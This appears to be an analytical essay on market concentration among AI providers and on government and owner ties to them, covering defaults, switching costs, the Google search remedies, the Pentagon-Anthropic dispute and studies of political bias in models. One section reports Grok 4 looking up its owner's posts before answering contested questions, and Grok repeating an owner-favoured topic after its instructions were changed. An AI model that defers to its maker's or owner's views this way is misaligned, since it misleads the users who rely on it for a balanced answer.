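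ChatGPT became the leading chatbot even though OpenAI did not own a phone operating system. In March 2025 Google estimated that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, against 140 million for the Gemini app. By then Google had agreements with Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo to distribute Gemini, and some Android phones came with a Gemini assistant installed. OpenAI also had partners, and Mehta lists its deals with Apple, T-Mobile and others. Perplexity's app came installed on new Motorola phones, but it was not on the home screen and owners could not open it with a voice command.

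Gemini's share of web visits to large chatbots has since grown to about a quarter. Its presence on Android may have helped, but if that were the main reason, its users would probably favour phones. Momentic's figures for the United States show that apps account for a smaller share of Gemini's users than of ChatGPT's. These figures may miss people who use Gemini through Android's built-in assistant, so they are only modest evidence against the importance of defaults.

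Defaults could matter more for AI agents than for chatbots. Someone who wants to ask a question can open any app, but an agent that reads messages and operates other apps needs permissions that the phone's operating system controls. Apple and Google could give their own agents better access than a rival's.

### Switching costs

Cloud computing is a better precedent than search for how hard it is to switch AI providers, because trying a rival search engine takes seconds. A company that leaves a cloud provider has to move its data and rewrite any software built around that provider's tools. In a survey by Asoni and colleagues, 47 per cent of organisations used more than one cloud provider, while 80 per cent used more than one foundation model. This suggests that using several models is easier than using several clouds.

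The more information a chatbot has stored about its user and the more it can do for them, the harder it is to leave. An assistant with a stored memory of its user's job, family and writing style has an advantage over a new one that starts with nothing. An assistant connected to a person's email, calendar and bank account is even harder to replace, because the user must set up the connections again and trust another company with them. In a business, employees write instructions and tests to suit one model and may have to redo them for another. Korinek and Vipra believe such inertia makes it far harder to win customers from a dominant firm. They add that flat monthly subscriptions discourage people from paying for a second service.

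Some of these barriers to switching may be temporary. A user can ask an assistant to write down what it remembers and paste the result into a rival, and AI can do part of the work of adapting software to a new model. But connected accounts and permissions are harder to copy as text. Existing evidence, mostly on chatbots and software that calls a model through an API, shows that customers add suppliers more often than they replace them. It offers little guidance on agents that have worked with the same accounts for years.

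### Control of adjacent layers

A company that controls one layer of a supply chain can favour its own products in the next. Apple and Google, for example, use their app stores to decide which apps phone owners can easily install and on what terms. Apple's long dispute with Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, over payments in iPhone apps has reached the Supreme Court (2026), which will hear arguments on 11 January 2027.

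Some layers of AI provision have far more firms than others. Asoni and colleagues counted about 1,600 companies making applications, 85 developing foundation models, 30 specialised computing providers, 20 chip designers and 5 chip manufacturers. The most obvious way to gain power over the other layers is to control one with few firms. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to stifle OpenAI while developing its own competing models.

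Model developers have similar power over the applications built on their models. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off access to Claude for Windsurf, a popular coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company about to join a rival. Ramzanali and Wheeler describe this as a supplier using a kill switch against a competitor. One could also see it as an ordinary refusal to supply a rival. Either way, a tool's maker has a problem if its customers want Claude and Anthropic won't supply it.

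Companies have been buying firms in neighbouring layers of the AI supply chain. Between 2015 and 2025, Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia made 88 acquisitions in the chain, while all other firms in the chip, computing and model layers made 102. In most of the deals, the buyer acquired a firm in a different layer, typically applications. Asoni and colleagues point out that integration across layers need not reduce competition. Cloud companies that design chips reduce their dependence on Nvidia, and Nvidia's partnerships with newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave create rivals for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A model developer may also get computing power more cheaply from a partner than on the open market.

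Integration across layers seems more likely to produce a few large groups than a single winner. Each group can support its own chatbot even if the chatbot would not survive alone, but an independent developer may depend on one of them for chips or customers.

### AI that speeds its maker's research

A developer whose internal models are better than its rivals' can use them to build the next model faster, which Korinek and Vipra call the intelligence feedback loop. Search and social media offer no close precedent for this. In 2024 the main evidence for the loop was Google's announcement that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, so better internal models can speed up much more of the work.

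Suppose a leading AI firm is six months ahead and its unreleased models make its research 20 per cent faster, while its follower has no such help. After two years the lead has grown to almost eleven months, measured in months of unaided research. If the follower can buy models that speed up its own research by 15 per cent, the lead grows only to about seven months. How much the lead grows depends on how much better the leader's internal models are than the ones its rivals can use. It also depends on how quickly research becomes harder, because the leader reaches the difficult problems first.

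Korinek and Vipra suggest that, in the extreme case, a model that can improve itself without human help would leave competitors ever further behind and create a large monopoly. The record so far does not show a leader pulling away, since the OECD found rapid turnover among the best models. But the OECD's figures cover models on sale, and a developer that kept its best model for its own research could have a growing lead that does not appear in them.

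### A changed assessment

Successive versions of Korinek and Vipra's paper show how quickly a lead in AI can shrink. When they circulated the first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model and OpenAI had most of the market.

By early 2024 Google had caught up with OpenAI. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both scored about 90 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, while the next model, from the French company Mistral, scored 81. In that version Korinek and Vipra expected concentration only at the frontier, with intense competition behind it. They were unsure whether any newcomer could match the two leaders.

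In November 2024 Korinek and Vipra reported that 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. Based on ratings from a leaderboard where people judge which of two models gives the better answer, OpenAI's best model would be expected to beat Google's 55 per cent of the time and Anthropic's 58 per cent. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra now described competition as fierce and saw little reason for concern if it stayed that way. But they remained pessimistic about the forces that could end it, and warned that tipping or integration with large technology companies might still concentrate the market.

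The comparison with the original GPT-4 overstates how far the followers had caught up, because that model was 20 months old by then. The leaderboard is more convincing evidence of close competition. But OpenAI kept a large lead in users and revenue even after losing most of its technical lead. Rivals may need much longer to win customers than to catch up in quality.

### The case against tipping

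Asoni and colleagues attribute the dominance of earlier platforms to network effects, data feedback and zero prices, and they argue that all three are weak or absent in AI. On prices, they reason that a new search engine could not undercut Google because Google was already free. AI models are expensive to run, so most providers charge for their better versions, and a newcomer can offer a lower price or a better model for the same money. This argument applies more to businesses than to the many consumers who use free chatbots.

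Three of the four authors work for Charles River Associates, a consultancy, and have advised technology companies on competition cases. Their work has included advising Microsoft on investigations into its partnership with OpenAI and its hiring from Inflection. The fourth, Chiara Farronato of Harvard, joined an economic advisory council at Anthropic after the research.

One survey, in which 38 per cent of respondents used four or more models, has been cited as evidence that organisations are hedging by using several. The survey went to the mailing list of a Harvard institute for digital business, and only 0.5 per cent of recipients responded, so the sample probably overrepresents organisations that like to experiment. Usage records from Microsoft's Azure suggest that most firms with several models still rely on one. Even a little-used second supplier has some value, since a customer who already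 uses it can more credibly threaten to leave the main one.

Asoni and colleagues cite OpenAI's overtaking of Google as evidence that AI leaders are vulnerable. In the 2010s Google owned DeepMind, had its own cloud and consumer products, and employed the researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It had nearly every advantage that supposedly makes a leader permanent, and it still lost the lead. But Google has since returned to a strong second place, and its money and distribution probably helped. Those advantages may protect a large company from elimination better than from losing first place.

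The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Korinek and Vipra largely agree with Asoni and colleagues about network effects and user data, but base their concern mainly on rising fixed costs, inertia and AI-assisted research. Asoni and colleagues leave fixed costs and AI-assisted research out of their comparison with earlier platforms. They also limit their conclusion to the present and accept that the situation could change if assistants come to rely on personal data or connect users with sellers.

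On this evidence, AI seems less likely than search was to end up dominated by a single firm. A small group at the frontier is more plausible, because high fixed costs limit how many firms can stay there, while large companies can finance their own entrants. The group's power over prices would then depend on how cheaply others could imitate its models.

### What courts and regulators have done

The US search case addressed several of these mechanisms. In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban its payments for default placement, partly because a ban would have hurt the companies Google pays. He found AI to be highly competitive, but extended the remedies to AI products to keep Google's dominance in search from carrying over to them.

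The detailed terms are in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which took effect in February 2026 and lasts six years:

- Google may not require phone makers to install Gemini in order to get its app store or other apps, and may not pay or pressure them to exclude rival AI products.
- Google may still pay for Gemini to be the default, but each agreement must end within a year. Apple and browser developers must remain free to promote rivals.
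- Google must share parts of its search index and user data with qualified competitors at marginal cost. They may use the data in AI products as well as search engines.
- Google must offer those competitors its search results for five years. In the first year they can use them for up to 40 per cent of their US queries, and the limit then falls so that they develop their own technology.

An AI company can qualify if it plans to compete in or with the search market and meets security standards. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta named OpenAI among the companies that should have no difficulty renewing their status. OpenAI, which has the most popular chatbot, can therefore benefit from a remedy against the company with the second most popular one.

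The judgment covers AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. The plaintiffs wanted it to cover anything that used generative AI, but Mehta thought this would include features unrelated to search in products such as Google Photos. The judgment might therefore not cover an agent built only to handle purchases or email. The restrictions on Google's deals with phone makers apply to devices sold in the United States. Mehta also declined to require screens where users choose a search engine, or to forbid Google from favouring its own products.

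Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the finding that it is a monopolist, MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October. The government wants the court to uphold that finding but reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). State enforcers argue that unless Google is banned from paying to be the default, it could use its illegal gains to buy the next generation of defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026. They are still arguing in the trial court over how far the existing order goes, according to Law360's *Google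 Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

In a case about Google's advertising technology, another judge chose to restrict the company's conduct rather than break it up, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. Such cases are slow. The government sued over search in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and obtained a final judgment more than five years later. If the AI market shifted as quickly as AI has changed since 2022, it could settle on a few firms before a court ruled.

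Rules that apply in advance could act sooner. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already forbids designated large platforms to favour their own products or discriminate between the businesses that depend on them. But the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services, as Ramzanali and Wheeler noted in May 2026. (Regulators have also had to deal with Meta's treatment of rival chatbots on WhatsApp.)

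Ramzanali and Wheeler want lawmakers to require providers of foundation models to treat dependent applications fairly, as earlier laws required of railways and telephone companies. A provider could still build its own coding tool, but it could not cut off a competing tool, slow it down, charge it an unjustifiably higher price, or use the competitor's data to copy its product. Korinek and Vipra raised a similar idea in 2024, based on American utility law, under which similar customers receiving similar services pay the same price. They pointed out that OpenAI had given a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which gave them an advantage over their competitors.

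In May 2026 this was still a proposal to Congress and state legislatures. The rule would be hard to enforce, since a provider short of computing power has to ration it, and a regulator would need to tell rationing from sabotage. It would limit what a dominant provider could do to the companies that build on its models, but would do little to stop a provider from becoming dominant, because it would not address fixed costs or AI-assisted research.

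## What ties a provider to a government or an owner, and whether its models' answers show it

The claim requires ties that let a government or a small group of owners direct what a provider does. Laws, contracts and voting rights show where such ties exist. Whether these ties affect the answers people get is a separate question, which researchers have studied by putting political questions to models from different countries and companies.

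### Four ties

A provider is tied to a government or an owner if it would have to change its conduct when that government or owner changed its mind. Being located in a country does not by itself create such a tie. Mistral, which is based in Paris, obeys French law, but a new French policy on Taiwan would not oblige it to retrain its models. A provider can also share a government's opinions without being tied to it. If a company's employees already agree with their government about Taiwan, their models may repeat the official view without any pressure, and would probably keep doing so after the government had dropped it.

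Legal compulsion is a government's power to order a provider to do something or to stop. General laws bind every company, so this tie is strong only where officials can direct one named company at short notice. The US government did so in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended two models to comply with an order most likely based on export-control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the government require a company to put defence work first.

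China has the most explicit rules on what a model must or must not say. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites subversion of the state or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical standard of February 2024 turned these duties into a test, in which a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a provider cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics at all. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt those offered only abroad.

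The United States has no comparable law, but in July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that limits federal agencies to buying language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued instructions in December, and agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors can show compliance largely through documents, such as usage policies and descriptions of the model. The order does not restrict what vendors sell to other customers, but a provider that maintains one model for all its customers might change it for everyone to keep the government's business.

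The order names "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an example of ideology, so its idea of neutrality is a political position. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had warned the year before, in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), that neutrality is poorly defined, which leaves rules enforcing it open to political abuse.

The US order works through the third tie, money, because it is a condition of purchase. A government can buy from a provider, invest in it, or grant the permits it needs to build data centres or export chips. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is about 1 per cent of the revenue Anthropic was earning by the end of the year.

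State investment can create a closer tie. In March 2025 state-owned groups in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, a model developer in Beijing. In August the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Owning shares does not always bring control, however. The US government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The money can also come from a foreign government. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in both OpenAI and xAI.

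The fourth tie is ownership. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and still controls it, though since February 2026 he has done so through his rocket company, SpaceX. He also controls X, where many people encounter xAI's chatbot, Grok. Founders have similar power at larger companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half at Google's parent company, Alphabet. The owner may also be a state. The Russian government controls Sberbank, which makes GigaChat, one of Russia's main models.

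Ownership is probably the strongest tie where one person or body has control, because an owner can have a model's instructions rewritten in an afternoon without telling anyone. A legal order can be just as forceful, but in at least some countries the provider can challenge it in court. Content rules act directly on a model's answers, but only on subjects the state cares about. Money is usually the weakest tie, because a provider can turn it down.

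### A provider in open conflict with its government

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

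Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. He made the formal determination on 3 March.

The determination rested on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the courts reached opposite results. (CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.) In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had not given the company a hearing first. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than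 any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel label of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote off-switch for Claude. The court replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version for ever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought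 the law was aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, only one of the two labels stands.

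Whether Anthropic is still aligned with the US government depends on which part of its conduct one considers, since a jurisdiction-aligned provider can still resist direction. The government tried to make Anthropic give up its two restrictions through a contract, a threat and a boycott, and all three failed. Yet when the June order arrived, three months after the label, the company cut off the two models for all its customers, as Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reported. The government could therefore decide who used Anthropic's models but could not set the terms on which its own military used them. It never tried to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to drop the restrictions, so the limits of its legal power remain unknown.

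The two sides also never fully broke off relations. Just after announcing the label, the Pentagon told Anthropic they were very close to a contract, and by August the government was discussing work with the company's newer model, Mythos.

The label may have more effect on other providers than on Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The possible loss is far greater than one $200 million agreement. According to Clearinghouse, Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A company that sells to defence contractors could reasonably give way before anyone threatened it, which would make money a stronger tie than Anthropic's refusal suggests.

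The dispute was about how the military could use Claude. It had little to do with what Claude tells its users about politics, although Trump called the company "woke". Researchers have to test a provider's models to find out whether its ties affect the models' answers.

### How models describe political figures

Buyl and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 19 models from eight countries. They had each model describe 3,991 politically prominent people, using plain requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden," in as many of the six official UN languages as it supported. They then gave each description to the same model in a new conversation and had it rate the writer's probable opinion of the person on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. This method is closer to ordinary use than a political questionnaire is, and models' answers to questionnaires often change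 with the wording.

Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders higher than American models answering in English did. The American models gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists. Because both the model and the language changed in this comparison, the differences could come from either or both. When Buyl and colleagues examined model and language separately, each had some effect. Models from Western countries were relatively favourable to people associated with minority groups, equality and human rights, while questions in Russian produced descriptions more critical of the West. The largest regional difference was between the models from Arab countries, of which there were only two, and all the others.

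At least three causes could produce such results. A model may absorb opinions from the text it learns from. The language of a question may bring out opinions common in that language. Or a developer may deliberately tune the answers after the main training. Only the last would be good evidence of a tie, and only if we knew why the developer did it.

Buyl and colleagues did not try to separate these causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that the study has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. The study's evidence on language and region is useful, but its method does not fully support its title.

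### Training text or later tuning

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which produces a base model. Then, in post-training, they train it on examples of good answers and ratings of answers until it behaves like an assistant. If political preferences came only from the text used in the first stage, the base model would already have them.

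Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with the chat versions that the same companies made from them. Three of the companies were Western and four were Chinese. The models read short stories about conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent also swapped the countries' names and asked which had acted less justifiably, to make sure that a model favoured a country rather than just the name that came first or a particular word. The main analysis used the 31 of 79 stories for which the models' answers were consistent enough.

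The scores are in log-odds, where zero means no preference, a positive score favours China and a negative score favours its opponents. The table shows the four Chinese models' answers in English. Yi's score before post-training was calculated by subtracting its shift from its final score.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training | Shift | Odds for China afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
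| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 | about 18 to 1 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.37 | about 0.9 to 1 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 | about 1.2 to 1 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 | about 0.5 to 1 |

Qwen's base model was close to neutral, while its chat version strongly favoured China, most of all against Japan, the United States and France. The preference was much weaker against Venezuela and Indonesia. The text used in the first stage of training can hardly explain such a large change alone, because both versions learned from it.

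The other three ended near neutral or, in Yi's case, somewhat against China. GLM's shift is hard to interpret because the model it was supposedly built on may already have had some post-training. The three Western models all moved away from China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven models therefore moved in the direction expected from their company's home country. If each direction were equally likely, a split of six to one or seven to none would occur 12.5 per cent of the time, so the count is weak evidence for a general rule. A test that also used the size of the shifts gave stronger support (p = 0.032), but Qwen accounts for much of the total shift. All seven models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the finding may not hold for the much larger models that most people use.

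Even a firm result would not prove that a government was responsible. No law requires American and French companies to favour their countries over China, yet their models also shifted in the expected direction. The people who write and rate example answers may bring their own opinions, and the definition of a tie excludes shared opinion. The Western shifts give a rough estimate of how large a shift can be without a content rule. Qwen's shift is 50% larger than the largest Western one, so deliberate tuning is more plausible there, although Alibaba might have done it to please Chinese customers as well as regulators.

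In the same experiment, all seven base models became more favourable to China when the stories were in Chinese, by about 0.3 on average. This suggests that Chinese-language text carries some preference for China. The chat versions moved by about 0.5 on average, but they varied so much that the difference could easily be chance, and those of Qwen and Baichuan became less favourable to China. Mistral's chat model moved from −1.46 to +0.45 on France when the stories were in French, but this result is unreliable because the model seldom gave either of the permitted answers in English.

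### Answers about Taiwan, Tiananmen and other sensitive subjects

China's content rules cover particular subjects, and models' answers differ most clearly when researchers ask about those subjects. In one of the best-known comparisons, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones in September 2025. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese state narratives as the American ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

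The ratio sounds more dramatic than the underlying percentages. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. About seven in eight of its Chinese answers repeated none, even though the questions covered subjects likely to provoke them. The agency also has an interest in the result. Its announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that the findings show why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This interest makes independent tests more valuable, though it is no reason to reject the numbers.

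In a later test by the same agency, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The agency had expanded its set of questions, so these figures are not comparable with DeepSeek's. The difference between languages could have arisen because Moonshot tuned the model for China's rules, which protect a mostly Chinese-speaking public, or because the model learned about these subjects from censored Chinese websites. Testing Kimi's base model in Chinese and English would help to distinguish between these explanations.

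Other models give the official line in both languages. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested various models on ten questions about Taiwan's status, in Chinese and English. All six Chinese models failed. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both languages, while MiniMax M2 got five out of ten in Chinese and six in English. An older DeepSeek model also scored five in Chinese, and the study infers from this that better reasoning brings more thorough censorship. Two models and ten questions are too few to support that conclusion. The scoring also counts Beijing's position on Taiwan as a wrong answer. This is acceptable for a test of whether models follow Beijing, but a low score doesn't by itself mean that a model is inaccurate.

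For some of the questions, Alibaba's server returned an error message instead of an answer from Qwen3 Max, which suggests that a filter outside the model had blocked the request. Developers can thus comply with a content rule in at least two ways, by training the model to follow it or by enforcing it in the service around the model.

Two studies of DeepSeek R1 suggest different sources for its unusual answers on sensitive Chinese subjects. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far the model's answers to 100 questions on such subjects departed from those of other, mostly Western, models. DeepSeek R1 differed significantly, but a copy on Amazon's cloud did not. Neither copy stood out on 100 sensitive questions about the United States, which rules out a general tendency to answer political questions unusually. The difference between the two copies suggests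 that much of the effect depends on who runs the model and how.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), however, found a pattern of internal activity in both DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 that corresponds to Chinese government positions. The researchers used 30 neutrally worded questions, on subjects from Tiananmen Square to the origins of the coronavirus, to measure how that pattern affects the answers. A pattern inside the model would remain if another company ran the model. Both findings could be right if the model contains a tendency that some services strengthen and others suppress.

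A refusal is harder to interpret than a slogan, because a model may refuse out of general caution about propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tried to separate this caution from censorship by comparing how often 19 models complied with requests involving claims critical of China, of a kind found in mainstream Western reporting, and with requests involving harmless political claims. In ten models the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical claims (83 per cent) than with the harmless ones (70 per cent), so its refusals reflected a broad caution about politics. The benchmark attributes part of the low compliance at two Chinese companies to political censorship, some of it applied by the provider's service rather than the model.

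### Models from the same country differ

If a government determined its companies' answers, models from one country should resemble each other, and on some subjects they do. All six Chinese models in the Taiwan test fell short, which is hard to explain by chance or by one company's habits. But the four Chinese chat models in Bladon and Bent's experiment differed widely, with odds of favouring China ranging from about 18 to 1 down to 1 to 2.

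The studies disagree on which Chinese company is closest to the state's views. Buyl and colleagues compared models from Alibaba and Baidu in Chinese and found Baidu's more favourable to China, Russia and central planning. They suggested that Alibaba was aiming at an international market. But the Alibaba model was from the Qwen 2.5 family, which Bladon and Bent found to be the most strongly pro-China of all. The two studies used different sizes of the model, and Buyl and colleagues measured the tone of biographies, while Bladon and Bent made models choose between countries. Where a company appears to stand politically depends considerably on the test, so a ranking from any single test deserves little trust.

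The strongest evidence against the idea that models' answers reflect their home country's views concerns moral values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models with those of Chinese and American people on two questionnaires. The first, answered by about a thousand people, covers moral intuitions such as loyalty and fairness. The second, answered by over five thousand, asks whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are ever justifiable.

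All the models, including those made in China, answered more like Americans. On the second questionnaire, the Chinese models leaned slightly less that way, but the difference was only about a tenth of the overall tilt. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, changed little. Training text is a natural explanation, since developers everywhere train their models on much of the same internet text, a lot of it in English.

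These results are compatible with strong state influence on a few subjects. China's rules don't prescribe a view on divorce, for example. Haslett and colleagues also had no Chinese responses to the survey's questions on security and political regimes, so they had to leave out the questions where a content rule would be most likely to affect a model's answers. A Chinese model may give fairly American answers about private morality and still give Beijing's answer on Taiwan. The experiments are therefore better evidence for a narrow effect of nationality, mostly on subjects the government cares about, than for a general national ideology. How much even a narrow effect would change readers' opinions is a separate question.

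American models also differ from each other. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with equality and sustainability, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. Buyl and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini. Shared politics among owners is unlikely to explain why OpenAI's models resemble Grok, since Musk has sued OpenAI and quarrelled publicly with its leaders. The difference between Grok and Gemini may therefore not reflect their owners' politics either.

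### Grok and its owner

That comparison used Grok 1.5, which predates the best-known signs of Musk's influence. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. Musk, who was born there, had often raised the subject. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation. The company reversed the change and began to publish the instructions.

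In June Musk objected to Grok's statement that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence, and promised to fix it. Early in July he announced a significant improvement, and xAI gave Grok new instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI apologised and withdrew the instructions. Musk could change the chatbot's politics almost at once, but he had much less control over what it would then say.

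A third episode involved Grok 4, which xAI released that same month. When users asked for its opinion on contested subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. Simon Willison, a programmer who reproduced this behaviour, found nothing in the published instructions directing it to do this. He suspected that the model identified xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so treated Musk's opinion as relevant. xAI gave much the same explanation and changed the instructions.

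If that account is right, nobody had to tune Grok 4 to follow its owner on these questions, whereas in the earlier episodes people at xAI had rewritten the instructions. Web search would then be another possible cause of such answers, alongside training text, language and deliberate tuning, because a model may look up what its maker thinks and answer accordingly.

These incidents show that an owner's views can reach a chatbot's answers, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens. Grok replies to users in public on X, so thousands of people could see and compare its strange answers. Most chatbots answer in private, where outsiders would find it much harder to notice small changes to the instructions.

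## When a government decides who may use a model

A government that can direct a provider may try to change its models' answers. It can also decide who may use the models, which requires no retraining and takes effect within hours.

### How dependence becomes leverage

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in a 2019 article, *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argued that in many international networks, most connections run through a few hubs. A government gains power over everyone who relies on a hub if it has legal authority over the hub and agencies able to use that authority.

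A government that has power over a network's hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman called the panopticon effect, and can deny others access, which they called the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, has been used in both ways. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union.

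When an AI service runs on a provider's machines, a government with power over the provider can obtain customers' data or cut off their access. A foreign ministry that drafts a negotiating position with an American chatbot sends the draft to an American company, which a US court can order to hand over data. Some providers also store what customers send. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to detect misuse. But the publicly known cases involving AI are about denial of access.

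The damage from losing access to a model depends on how long it takes to switch to a replacement. Suppose a company earns €50,000 a day from software built on one model. If it needs ten days to adapt the software to another model, a sudden cut-off costs it €500,000. If it has already tested a second model and can switch in an hour, it loses about €2,000. A cut-off makes later threats to withdraw access less effective, because it gives the affected customers a reason to prepare a replacement.

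### The suspension of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company would not release it to the public. Selected companies and agencies received it through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing such models. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered. A developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together. Lobbying had reportedly shortened the review from 90 days,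 according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

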